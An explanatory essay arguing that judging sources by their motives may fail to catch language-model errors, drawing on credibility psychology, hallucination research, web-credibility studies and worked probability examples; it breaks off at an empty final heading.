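# Errors without a motive: how language models go wrong and why judging sources by their incentives may not catch it

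## The claim and the terms needed to test it

The incentive heuristic is the rule of doubting a claim more when its source benefits from people believing it. Health agencies teach it to people who look things up online. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make many false statements that benefit nobody. Readers who are less careful when they see no motive for deception may therefore trust these programs on questions where the lack of a motive is no evidence of accuracy.

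The US National Library of Medicine uses an invented website to teach people to judge sources by their incentives. In MedlinePlus' *Evaluating Internet Health Information Tutorial*, the learner visits the "Institute for a Healthier Heart", notices a shopping cart at the top of the page, and finds that it leads to $35 vitamins from HeartDrugz, the company that funds the site. MedlinePlus warns that health information may be biased and misleading when a company writes it to promote its own products. The Office of Dietary Supplements at the US National Institutes of Health gives similar advice. *How To Evaluate Health Information on the Internet* puts the questions of who pays for a site and what the site is for before those about evidence and how current the page is.

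An Individual Savings Account, or ISA, is a UK account in which savings grow free of tax. The UK government's page *Individual Savings Accounts* gives £20,000 as the most anyone can save in ISAs in the 2026 to 2027 tax year. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes a September 2025 test in which the consumer group Which? asked chatbots how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the planted error and gave advice on investing the £25,000, which could have led a saver to break the tax rules. The false figure came from the testers' own question and nobody stood to profit from it, so a reader looking for a sales motive would have found none.

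Newer models still make this kind of mistake. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) wrote questions on health, science and general knowledge with built-in assumptions, some worded mildly and some firmly. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were 2–11% more accurate than other models but still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false assumptions.

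Philosophers distinguish competence from sincerity, which helps explain the difference between the vitamins and the ISA. Magnus (2025) explains in *On trusting chatbots* that trusting what somebody tells us normally requires both. Looking for a motive is a check on sincerity, but the ISA answer was a failure of competence. Magnus also argues that sincerity does not even apply to a chatbot, because it has no beliefs in the usual sense that its words could match or contradict.

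### What a language model does and what counts as an error

A language model takes some text and computes which word is likely to come next, then repeats that step to produce whole answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a model. In pre-training, an algorithm runs the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it when its predictions are poor. In post-training, developers reward some outputs and penalise others, often based on people's ratings. The public uses products that contain more than a model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window and access to the web. A chatbot may therefore answer from its training alone or use retrieval, which means looking up documents before or while answering. Pre-training text isn't labelled as true or false,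 as OpenAI explained in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), so the model directly learns what fluent text looks like rather than which statements are true.

A model error is a false or outdated statement, or a wrong result, that a language model gives as if it were correct. The better-known word, "hallucination", covers less, and researchers disagree about how much less. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's post, uses the word for plausible falsehoods and treats these as a special case of error. It also mentions a common rival definition, output that has no basis in the training data or the prompt (what the user typed). The choice of definition affects how the ISA answer is classified. Its advice on a £25,000 allowance rests on a plausible falsehood, but the figure was in the prompt, so under the rival definition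 the advice might not be a hallucination.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies relevant to the chatbots that companies and public bodies offer. It uses another definition of hallucination, which is plausible output that is unfaithful to the relevant source, policy, evidence or decision context. This definition fits cases such as an airline's chatbot misstating the airline's refund rules. Because definitions vary, hallucination rates from different studies often measure different things.

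A model can also abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of how often a model misleads people, and someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the error rate. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI found that two of its models had nearly equal accuracy, 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini. But gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong.

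### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between how confident someone is in a set of answers and how many of them are right. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, give the standard example: a person or a model that reports 75% confidence across many answers has ideal calibration if 75% of them turn out correct. (Magnus uses the same word for something else, testing a source on matters one already knows about.)

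Discrimination, which Steyvers and Peters call sensitivity, is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 is perfect separation. A model can have this ability and still be overconfident. GPT-3.5, a model long since superseded, scored 0.778 on a set of multiple-choice questions, so its confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it was overconfident throughout.

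Calibration and discrimination apply to readers as well as to models, and a study that measures only readers' average trust can miss failures in both. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time on both savings rules and vaccines. A reader who follows the incentive heuristic puts 98% trust in the savings answers and 82% in the vaccine answers. Average trust is 90%, so the reader looks perfectly calibrated overall. But the reader expects 2 errors in every hundred savings answers and 18 in every hundred vaccine answers, when the actual number is 10 for each. The reader's discrimination is 0.5, because errors are equally common in both topics.

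### Four properties of a topic

When people call a topic "controversial" or "safe", they may have any of four things in mind: whether someone gains from a falsehood about it, whether people dispute the facts, how high the stakes are (what the reader loses by acting on a wrong answer), and how well documented it is. Each can vary without the others.

| Question | Who gains from a false answer? | Do people dispute the facts? | Stakes | Documentation |
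| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do heart vitamins prevent disease? | Sellers | Yes | High | Plentiful, much of it advertising |
| How much can a saver pay into ISAs this year? | Nobody | No | Moderate | Plentiful and official |
| How does a UK taxpayer claim a refund? | Firms that charge for a free service | No | Moderate | Plentiful and official |
| How much paracetamol can a four-year-old take? | Nobody | No | Very high | Plentiful |
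| When did Homer live? | Nobody | Yes | Low | Plentiful but inconclusive |
| What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation? | Nobody | No | Low | Sparse |

A topic is contested if organised groups dispute the facts or gain from spreading falsehoods, and mundane if nobody has a notable interest in deceiving the reader about it. Mundane topics can still be important. The paracetamol question is as mundane as the ISA question, but a wrong answer to it could put a child in hospital.

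Tax refunds are the awkward case because no one disputes how the tax office's free tool works, but Laughlin describes paid refund firms, notorious for high fees, that profit when taxpayers use them instead. The subject looks so dull that a reader might never think to ask who gains.

Stakes are the property most likely to confound a study. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, studied 192 users and found that experiencing hallucinations did not make them distrust everything. Their trust varied with context, including perceived risk and the stakes of the decision. So a parent who double-checks a paracetamol dose is probably thinking about the child rather than anyone's motives. If an experiment finds that people check medical answers more than trivia, that result alone doesn't show whether they are using the incentive heuristic.

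Facts also differ in how well they are documented. A long-tail fact is one that appears rarely in the text a model learned from. The dissertation title is a fair example. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for it, none of which searched the web, and all three gave a wrong title. Models can also get a well-documented fact wrong, such as the ISA limit, which the government states in a single sentence.

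### The claim in five steps

The claim that the incentive heuristic misdirects people's trust in language models consists of five claims, any one of which could be false even if the others were true.

1. People use motive as a cue. They trust an online claim less when they see that its source gains from it.
2. On the web, the cue predicts falsehood. Claims from sources with something to gain are wrong more often than other claims.
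3. Model errors have a different distribution. A model's error rate on a topic does not rise with what somebody could gain from a falsehood there.
4. People carry the cue over to models. They doubt or check a model's answers less on topics where they can see nobody with a motive.
5. Their trust is miscalibrated as a result, and in particular too high on mundane topics.

Schneier and Sanders (2025) make the strongest claim about how errors are distributed. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, they write that language models make errors at seemingly random times and that these errors do not cluster around particular topics, so a model might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. They argue this without giving measurements, and they probably overstate how even the distribution is, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes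 capabilities as uneven, or "jagged", with excellent performance on some hard tasks and poor performance on some basic ones.

The claim requires only that error rates be unrelated to motive, even if they vary by topic. The difficulty is that motive may be correlated with other things that affect accuracy. Vaccines attract people who spread falsehoods, but they also attract a great deal of careful writing, and a model could easily do better on them than on an obscure tax form. The incentive heuristic would then make readers more suspicious of the more accurate answers. Alternatively, the falsehoods could enter the training text and make models worse on contested topics. In that case the heuristic would work, but for reasons unrelated to the model's motives.

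Readers might carry the cue over to chatbots in two ways. They might judge each topic separately, and be less careful with answers about ISAs because they think nobody has a reason to lie about them. Or they might judge the chatbot as a single source, decide that a machine has no motive to mislead, and be less careful with all its answers. Judging by topic predicts more trust on mundane questions than on contested ones. Judging the chatbot as a whole predicts higher trust on all questions and no such gap, which would still be a mistake about motives, but not the one in the claim.

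There is very little direct evidence on whether people scrutinise a chatbot's answers more on some subjects than on others. Blanchard and colleagues separate skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Someone can doubt an answer and still act on it. Nearly all the studies in their review measured reliance, few measured skepticism, and none compared categories of content within a single study, so the question was still open in June 2026. The categories these reviewers have in mind, such as numbers, citations and medical guidance, are also ones that readers might know to be error-prone or high-stakes, so an experiment that varied them would still need to vary motive separately.

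Whether the whole problem shrinks as models improve depends on how people's trust in them changes. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reported that AI tools might be hallucinating less but that their remaining errors came in polished, confident language. It also raised the possibility that people would stop checking once answers were right often enough. Overreliance means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. If error rates halve and people stop checking, the rate of overreliance per error can rise even as errors become rarer.

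### Errors that no communicator intends

Shao's *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025) is the fullest academic account of motiveless error. It opens with a case in which Google's AI Overview, the summary above search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Google did not intend to mislead anyone. Shao defines misinformation broadly, as any content that contradicts the best available evidence, and argues that hallucinations are a distinct form of it because no communicator intends them. A user's question prompts the output, but nobody believes the falsehood or chooses it.

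Shao organises the subject using the terms supply and demand, borrowed from communication research. Supply is how false messages arise, through gaps in human knowledge, gaps and biases in the training data, opaque training and weak filtering afterwards. Demand is how people interpret the messages and react, for instance to a fluent and authoritative tone. In Shao's view, many existing remedies, such as fact-checking and accuracy nudges (short reminders to consider whether something is true), assume an intentional communicator.

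Shao makes a conceptual argument with no new data, calls the framework provisional and asks for empirical validation, including of the suggestion that hallucinations are especially persuasive. The point about remedies also seems too broad, because a fact-checker can compare a claim with the evidence whether or not anyone lied. The practical problems are that a hallucination often has no author or agenda to challenge, and that a chatbot's answer usually reaches one person in private, where no fact-checker will see it. The remedy that does depend on a motive is the heart-vitamin tutorial's advice to find out who pays.

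People also make errors without a motive. A friend who misremembers the ISA limit gains nothing by it, and Shao's broad definition of misinformation already includes honest mistakes. But listeners can notice signs of human error without considering motive. Schneier and Sanders point out that human mistakes tend to come at the edges of what a person knows, to get worse with fatigue and distraction, and to come from people who will also say "I don't know" when asked about the same subject. A chatbot that advises on a £25,000 allowance in the same even tone it uses for correct answers gives the listener far fewer signs of error.

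## How people judge a source by its motives

Psychologists had studied how motives affect belief for decades before the web. They define credibility as how believable a source or message seems to the person receiving it, and they usually divide it into expertise (whether the source knows the truth) and trustworthiness (whether it is willing to tell it). These correspond closely to Magnus's competence and sincerity. Metzger and Flanagin (2015), in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*, stress that credibility is a perception, so two readers can judge the same page differently and a page can be both credible and wrong.

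Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave participants articles arguing a position on issues such as whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription. Some participants thought the article came from a medical journal and others thought it came from a popular magazine. A psychology textbook from Macmillan reports that people were more likely to agree with the article when they thought it came from the journal. Over time, though, participants tended to separate what they had read from where they had read it, and the source mattered less, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of such experiments in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004) and found that highly credible sources are generally more persuasive, although credibility is a liability under certain conditions.

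### Sources that do not know and sources that will not say

The antihistamine experiment couldn't separate the two parts of credibility, because a medical journal presumably both knows more about drugs than a popular magazine and has less reason to sensationalise them. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment that could, run by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978). Participants read about a small town whose main company had to change how it disposed of waste. Changing quickly would put the company's finances at risk, while changing slowly might permanently ruin the local river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech supporting the environmental side. The experimenters varied the lawyer's past (ties to industry or to environmental groups) and the audience (company workers, or environmentalists and people who depended on tourism).

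Eagly and colleagues distinguished two kinds of bias. A source has a knowledge bias when its own picture of the facts is unreliable. For example, a lawyer with an environmental past might sincerely see the facts in a slanted way. A source has a reporting bias when it isn't willing to pass on the facts accurately. For example, a lawyer speaking to environmentalists might tell them what they want to hear. Both biases made the speech less persuasive, but participants considered the lawyer with the environmental past sincere though mistaken, and the one who agreed with the audience insincere.

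The founder of a vitamin company may lie about the vitamins, or may have a knowledge bias and honestly believe in them after years of reading only the favourable studies. A reader who asks who profits will be wary in either case, without having to work out which it is. But a knowledge bias can also come from limited information alone, and then asking who profits won't help. The argument theorist Daniel O'Keefe, quoted in LibreTexts' *Persuasive Strategies Related to the Source*, counts sincere but uninformed speakers as unreliable guides, along with informed ones who mislead.

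According to Wood, people make these judgments by first using what they know about a source to predict which side it will take. After hearing the message, they ask why the source took that side. If its background or audience is enough to explain the message, they are less likely to think the facts explain it, which psychologists call discounting. If the message goes against what the background and audience would predict, they are more likely to think the facts explain it, which is called augmentation.

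A made-up example shows why this is sensible. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a used car has a sound engine. The seller calls a sound engine sound 99% of the time, but also calls a faulty engine sound 90% of the time. If the seller says the engine is sound, the buyer's estimate should rise only to about 52% (99 / (99 + 90)). If it is instead passed by a mechanic with no stake in the sale, who passes 95% of sound engines and 10% of faulty ones, the estimate should rise to about 90%. If the seller admits to a fault, the chance of a fault rises to about 91% (10 / (10 + 1)), because the seller rarely calls a sound engine faulty.

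The seller's assurance is almost worthless as evidence that the engine is sound, but it isn't evidence that the engine is faulty. People who treat a motive as proof of a lie go too far, because a motive only justifies giving the claim less weight.

Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, tested how people combine the two parts of credibility. In five experiments, participants estimated the value of hypothetical used cars from the list price, the estimates of people who had examined the car, or both. These people differed in mechanical expertise, and each was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or neutral. The bias in this set-up has an obvious direction. A friend of the seller will probably aim high, so a buyer can use the estimate after taking something off it. The buyer can't correct for ignorance in the same way, because an uninformed estimate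 might be wrong in either direction.

### Arguing against one's own interest

In the best-known demonstration of augmentation, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had people read an argument about how much power courts and prosecutors should have, attributed either to a convicted criminal or to a respected official. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts. But he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, as Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* also recounts, and about as effective as the official making the same case. His expertise and character were the same in both versions, and the only difference was whether he stood to gain from what he argued.

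Wood lists about ten studies in which speakers who said something unexpected generally came across as more honest and expert, and were more persuasive, than speakers who said what people expected. But this comparison can exaggerate how much people discount an interested source, because some of the gap comes from the extra credit they give the surprising one. Koeske and Crano (1968) included a speaker about whom participants had no expectations. The predictable speaker was slightly less credible than this one but just as persuasive. Wood also notes that the predicted effects didn't always appear, perhaps because few of the experimenters had checked what participants expected the speaker to say. So the evidence that people reward statements against interest looks stronger than the evidence that they discount ordinary self-serving ones.

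Other experiments changed whether listeners thought anyone was trying to persuade them. Walster and Festinger (1962) played participants a recording that they took for two graduate students talking in the next room. Participants who thought the students didn't know they were there moved further towards the students' opinions than those who thought the students knew, presumably because people who don't know they have an audience have no reason to shape what they say. Petty and Cacioppo (1979) found that people were less convinced by arguments on an issue they cared about when they knew in advance that someone wanted to persuade them.

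People can also see a source's motive and be persuaded anyway. The Macmillan textbook gives the example of Dennis Haysbert, an actor who advertises Allstate insurance. Viewers know Allstate pays him and have no reason to think he understands insurance. The textbook attributes his success to his good looks and apparent straightforwardness. This is one author's interpretation of an advertising campaign, not an experiment, but it fits the wider finding that attractive speakers can persuade without being credible.

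### How early the habit starts

Children start to discount self-interested claims at around age eight. In *The Development of Cynicism* (2005), Mills and Keil told stories to sixty children in three groups with average ages of 6, 8 and 10. In one story, a boy called Michael runs a race for a prize and the result is unclear. Jarrett reports in *You would say that* (2005) that the 8- and 10-year-olds, like adults, were more likely to believe Michael if he claimed to have lost than if he claimed to have won. The 6-year-olds were more likely to believe him if he claimed to have won. They seemed to assume that a boy who wanted to win would have won.

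In a second experiment, Mills and Keil told children whether the character's claim was true. If it was false, the children chose one of three explanations, which were a lie, a mistake or an unintentional bias. Even 6-year-olds tended to call a false claim a lie when it served the character and a mistake when it didn't. Only the 12-year-olds often chose bias. The youngest children therefore understood that people can make honest mistakes, but they used the character's interests to decide which false claims were honest mistakes.

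Some related abilities appear earlier. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that 3-year-olds already preferred information from a kind speaker to information from a mean one. Children began to understand that what a known liar tells them is false only at four. At about the same age, they began to spot lies when told that the speaker meant to deceive them, and they improved over the next two years. In *Developing the Bias Blind Spot*, children as young as 7 also rated others as more likely than themselves to behave in a biased way, as adults do.

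### Persuasion knowledge and epistemic vigilance

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn to cope with advertising and selling. In the model, an agent tries to persuade a target, who has goals of their own. Over the years, the target builds up beliefs about what marketers want, which tactics they use, how those tactics work on the mind, and which of them are fair. A shopper who has learned that sales staff flatter customers will treat a compliment about a coat as part of the sale and give it little weight as an opinion. The shopper might still buy the coat, because coping in this model means pursuing one's own goals, which doesn't always require resisting persuasion.

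People don't always use this knowledge when they have it. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), as reported in the study notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, found that whether people infer a persuasive motive depends on how easily such motives come to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. A busy shopper may miss a tactic that a bystander would notice. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes persuasion knowledge as literacy in common marketing tactics, plus assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve. It is therefore quite specialised knowledge about persuaders, which people use when they think one is present.

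People depend heavily on what others tell them, which exposes them to being misled by accident or on purpose. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that communication could remain worthwhile only if people had ways to limit this risk, and that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for doing so. Some of these assess the source's competence and goodwill, and others assess how well the content fits with what the listener already believes.

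Vigilance of this kind covers accidents as well as deception, which matters for the claim about language models. Judging incentives is only one part of how people decide what to believe. A reader who sees no motive to mislead might still notice that an answer contradicts something they know, or that the source lacks expertise on the subject. Anyone who argues that the absence of a motive makes people careless therefore has to show that these other checks don't compensate. Content checks are probably weakest on subjects the reader knows little about, which are also the subjects people most need to ask about.

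### The motive cue on the web

On the web, readers have to find out for themselves who is speaking and why. Metzger, Flanagin and Medders (2010) held focus groups with 109 participants about how they decide what to believe online. Metzger and Flanagin's later chapter lists the six shortcuts that emerged:

- Reputation: people favour a source whose name they recognise.
- Endorsement: they trust what others trust, including strangers who leave ratings.
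- Consistency: they stop checking once a second source agrees.
- Self-confirmation: they believe what fits their existing opinions.
- Expectancy violation: they reject a site that surprises them badly, for example with typing errors or a request for too much personal information.
- Persuasive intent: they doubt information that may be biased, usually for commercial reasons.

The persuasive intent heuristic is the closest thing in this literature to the incentive heuristic. According to Metzger and Flanagin, advertising where readers don't expect it seems to set off an immediate defensive reaction, and they mistrust the information without examining it further. The cue can therefore replace checking instead of prompting it. The focus groups are good evidence that people know this heuristic and say they use it. They can't show how strongly it affects belief compared with the other five heuristics,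 because participants described their habits and nobody measured them.

Studies of web users suggest that people judge sources by many cues besides motive. Fogg and colleagues (2003) identified more than 18 classes of cue that people used across ten kinds of website. People relied most on how the site looked, which is very little help in working out who gains from a claim. People report that they verify online information only "rarely" to "occasionally" and prefer the methods that take least effort. However, respondents to a survey of 3,991 American adults also reported slower strategies, such as double-checking facts and looking at other sites, so the shortcuts don't completely replace more careful work.

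How much people check also depends on the kind of information. Flanagin and Metzger (2000) found that people made significantly more effort to verify factual or reference information than entertainment. Metzger explains this by the stakes rather than the source's motives, arguing that readers put in effort when they are able to and think a mistake would matter. They would therefore check a medical claim more carefully than a fact about a band.

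Children do not always discount a source that has something to gain. Eastin, Yang and Nathanson (2006) found that children gave their highest credibility ratings to sites with advertising and no named source, even though they often believed that the advertiser had written the page. Mills and Keil's stories made the character's interest obvious, but on a website a child has to notice the advertisement, work out who paid for it and connect that to the claim. According to Fogg's account of web credibility, a cue affects readers of any kind only if they notice it and then interpret it.

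Teachers and librarians try to make readers better at judging a source by its motives. For example, MedlinePlus and the Office of Dietary Supplements advise readers to find out who pays for a site, and many university libraries use the CRAAP test, a checklist whose last letter stands for purpose. In Metzger and Flanagin's surveys, people with formal training in judging credibility were more concerned about it and trusted online information less. That is an improvement only if the pages they trust less are the unreliable ones.

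### Whether motive predicts falsehood online

The second step of the claim is that the cue predicts falsehood on the web. There are obvious reasons to expect this, since a company selling a useless vitamin would lose sales by admitting that it doesn't work. But the signs readers look for, such as advertising, are only loosely related to whether the source has a reason to mislead them about the particular topic.

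Fallis and Frické (2002), in *Indicators of Accuracy of Consumer Health Information on the Internet*, tested some of these signs. They compared web pages about treating a child's fever at home with authoritative medical guidance to see which features of a page went with accuracy. Advertising, the most familiar sign of a commercial source, didn't predict inaccuracy. An address ending in .org, a rough sign of a non-commercial source, did predict accuracy, as did a copyright notice and the logo of a scheme that certified health sites.

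This was one medical topic on the early web, so it can't settle the general question, but the result about advertising makes sense. A page on fever might carry advertisements for holidays or cars, and neither advertiser cares what the page recommends for a temperature of 39 degrees. Motive should predict falsehood when the claim itself earns the money, as with the heart vitamins, but very little when the money comes from somewhere else. A shop also has a commercial interest in its website, but it is probably the best source for its own opening hours, because it loses customers if they are wrong.

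Non-commercial pages can be wrong too. Metzger and Flanagin point out that much online information is never checked by an editor or other gatekeeper, which makes it more likely to be out of date, incomplete or inaccurate. If an enthusiast wrote a page about savings limits ten years ago and never updated it, the figures are wrong even though the writer had no motive to mislead anyone.

Sources with a strong motive can also hide it. The Macmillan textbook describes agencies that pay writers to pose as delighted customers in online reviews, sometimes with deliberate typing errors to seem like ordinary people. Readers might turn to reviews to avoid the seller's bias. Utz, Kerkhof and van den Bos (2012) found that customer reviews predicted how trustworthy people considered an online shop better than the shop's reputation or its security seals did. The usual explanation is that a shop can't easily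 control what many strangers write. This is a reasonable inference only if the shop isn't paying them.

A non-profit appearance can mislead experienced readers too. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Wineburg and McGrew (2019) watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. In one task, participants compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main US professional body for children's doctors, with the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. Both have .org addresses and professional-looking pages. Most of the students thought the breakaway group's page was more reliable, and some historians were misled as well.

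The fact-checkers did much better because they spent little time on the pages themselves and instead opened new tabs to look up what other people had written about each organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this method lateral reading. The historians and students also cared about motive, but they looked for it on a page that the organisation itself had designed. Anyone who looked only for a shopping cart would have missed a political motive.

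Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that requiring sources to declare their motives can make things worse. Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a better look at the jar sent them a suggestion. Some advisers were paid more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Some of the participants whose advisers were rewarded for high estimates learned how their adviser was paid.

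Participants who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice, but not enough. Advisers inflated their suggestions more when they knew the conflict had been disclosed, perhaps because they expected participants to discount the advice or because they felt the warning made exaggeration acceptable. As a result, participants made worse estimates than they did without disclosure, and advisers earned more. Participants knew which way to correct for the advisers' motive but not by how much. Real advisers have reputations and repeat customers, which might restrain them more than a single laboratory session did.

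This evidence supports the second step, but in a weaker form than the usual advice suggests. A direct stake in a particular claim is a good reason to doubt it. Visible commerce on a page is a poor guide to whether the source has such a stake, and a page without it may come from a source with a hidden motive or may simply be wrong.

### Bounded distrust

Scott Alexander's essay *Bounded Distrust* (2022) offers a more refined version of the rule, in which people learn which lies a particular source would tell and which it wouldn't. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, imagines a liberal who doesn't trust Fox News, the conservative American broadcaster. One day the channel reports a mass shooting at a baseball stadium, with live pictures of people running away. Alexander thinks the viewer should believe the report, because Fox might slant its coverage, choose guests who blame the wrong people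 or leave out an inconvenient fact, but it wouldn't invent the shooting.

A motive to deceive isn't enough to make a lie worthwhile, because a source also has to consider how likely it is to be caught and what would happen if it were. If a news channel invented a shooting at a stadium, thousands of people could confirm within minutes that it hadn't happened, and the channel would look ridiculous. But hardly anyone can prove that a panel discussion was one-sided. A biased source can therefore mislead through emphasis and selection much more easily than it can fabricate, and a reader who knows this can get a good deal of accurate information from a source they dislike.

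This improves on the incentive heuristic where the simple rule is crudest. It explains why people can believe the shop's opening hours but not its customer testimonials, and why it would be a mistake to ignore a biased newspaper altogether. It also applies to scientists and official bodies, who may report their data correctly but choose words that favour a conclusion.

Judging a source this way takes a great deal of knowledge. Alexander treats it as a skill that only some readers have, and two people can sincerely disagree about where a source's limits lie. Readers who get the limits wrong may believe a slanted summary because its facts are real, or reject a true report because the source has misled them before. Readers can learn these limits only if the source has a long public record and something to lose. A national broadcaster has both, but a page the reader just found through a search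 engine usually has neither.

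## When checking by motive finds errors and when it misses them

Judging which lies a source would tell is hard, but probability theory shows how much that judgment should matter. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an urn containing a thousand numbers. Someone draws one, and a witness who lies one time in ten announces that it was 79. If the witness has no reason to prefer one false number to another, there is a 90% chance that the number really was 79. Now suppose the witness still lies one time in ten but has bet on 79, so that one lie in 9 would name it instead of one in 999. The chance that the announcement is true then falls to 9 in 120, or 7.5%.

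### Two ways for a source to be wrong

Honest witnesses make mistakes too. Laplace, in *On the Probability of Testimonies* (1820), therefore gave sincerity and competence separate probabilities. When a question has many possible answers, a statement is almost never true unless the witness is both sincere and right about the facts, because a lie or a mistake will rarely hit on the right answer by luck. The chance that a human source is wrong is then roughly

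h + (1 − h) × d

where h is the chance that the source is honestly mistaken and d is the chance that it deceives when it knows the truth. If h is 3% and d is 28%, the source is wrong about 30% of the time. (Yes-or-no questions are slightly different, because a liar who is also mistaken tells the truth by accident.)

People seem to consider both a speaker's knowledge and the speaker's intentions from an early age. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, built a mathematical model of a child who hears someone name an unfamiliar object and has to work out the right name, whether the speaker knows it and whether the speaker wants to help. The model matched the choices of four-year-olds in four sets of experiments, but simpler versions that included only knowledge or only intentions did not.

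The incentive heuristic is a way of estimating d. It works well when d varies a lot between topics and h is small and fairly steady.

A language model has no d of its own, but it can pass on other people's falsehoods. Its chance of being wrong is roughly

m + (1 − m) × c

where m is the chance that the model introduces an error itself and c is the chance that it otherwise repeats a falsehood from its training text or from a page it has retrieved. Inherited falsehoods don't always have a motive behind them. The April Fool's story about bees was a joke, and *New sources of inaccuracy?* also describes models learning from errors that earlier models put online. However, the same essay mentions poisoned retrieval, in which someone plants false material for a model to find. So c may be higher on topics where somebody gains from a falsehood. The formula also leaves out any influence of a developer's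 own commercial interests on the answers, which would need a further term.

### A worked example

Suppose a reader asks 1,000 questions. Somebody would gain from a false answer to 200 of them, and the reader checks only those 200. Assume that every check catches any error. The error rates in this example are invented.

| | Web sources | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate on the 200 suspected questions | 30% | 4% |
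| Error rate on the other 800 | 3% | 8% |
| Total errors | 84 | 72 |
| Errors the reader finds | 60 | 8 |
| Errors the reader misses | 24 | 64 |
| Errors that 200 random checks would find | About 17 | About 14 |

The rule works very well on the web, where the reader finds 71% of the errors by checking a fifth of the answers. With the language model, the reader checks the same number of answers but finds only 11% of the errors, fewer than they would find by choosing 200 questions at random.

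The model is more accurate than the web here, with 72 errors against 84. But a reader who switches from the web to the model and keeps the same checking habit will believe 64 false answers instead of 24. A more accurate source can leave people with more false beliefs if its errors are in answers they don't check.

The heuristic accounts for only a small part of the 64 missed errors. A reader who knew the true error rates would spend all 200 checks on unsuspected questions and find about 16 errors, still missing 56. Most errors are missed because they are spread thinly over many questions, and no rule based only on these two groups of topics could find many of them with 200 checks. Checking by motive finds about 6 fewer errors than random checking and 8 fewer than the best choice of topics.

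### The break-even condition

Let N be the number of questions and s the share on suspected topics. Let a be the error rate on suspected topics and b the error rate on the others. Checking all the suspected questions finds N × s × a errors. The same number of random checks finds errors at the average rate, which is s × a + (1 − s) × b. Subtracting one result from the other gives the advantage of the rule over random checking:

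N × s × (1 − s) × (a − b)

This is positive only if a is greater than b, so the rule beats random checking only if errors are more frequent on the topics the reader suspects. In the example, the rule finds about 43 more errors than random checking on the web and about 6 fewer with the model.

If the model's error rate were 7.2% on every topic, the rule would find about 14 of the 72 errors, the same as random checking, because the reader's suspicions would be unrelated to where the errors were. The heuristic would then be useless for choosing which answers to check, which is enough to support the claim about it. It would be worse than chance only if the model were more accurate on contested topics than on mundane ones.

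Inherited falsehoods can make checking by motive more effective than random checking, even when a model introduces fewer errors of its own on contested topics. Suppose it introduces errors in 2% of its answers on contested topics and 8% on mundane ones. Checking by motive would beat random checking if inherited falsehoods added more than about 6 percentage points on contested topics and nothing on mundane ones. Evidence that models repeat some propaganda or advertising therefore doesn't show that the heuristic works, because they have to repeat enough of it to outweigh any other differences in accuracy.

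Real readers rarely check everything on one kind of topic and nothing on another. If they check a fraction u of the suspected answers and a fraction w of the others, their advantage over the same number of random checks is

N × s × (1 − s) × (u − w) × (a − b)

Suppose the reader checks half of the suspected answers and one in eight of the others, for 200 checks again. The reader then finds 12 of the model's errors, compared with 8 under the strict rule and about 14 with random checking. If readers check both kinds of topic equally often, u − w is zero and the heuristic doesn't affect which errors they find, however unevenly the errors are distributed.

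The assumption that every check succeeds is generous. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while searching for information with a chatbot, but some still relied on the chatbot too much, and some even checked its answer by asking the same chatbot. If checks fail equally often on every topic, the number of errors found falls by the same proportion on each, and the break-even condition stays the same. But if the falsehoods on a contested topic also fill the search results, checks will fail more often on that topic, and errors there will have to be correspondingly more common for the rule to break even.

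### Too much trust and misplaced doubt

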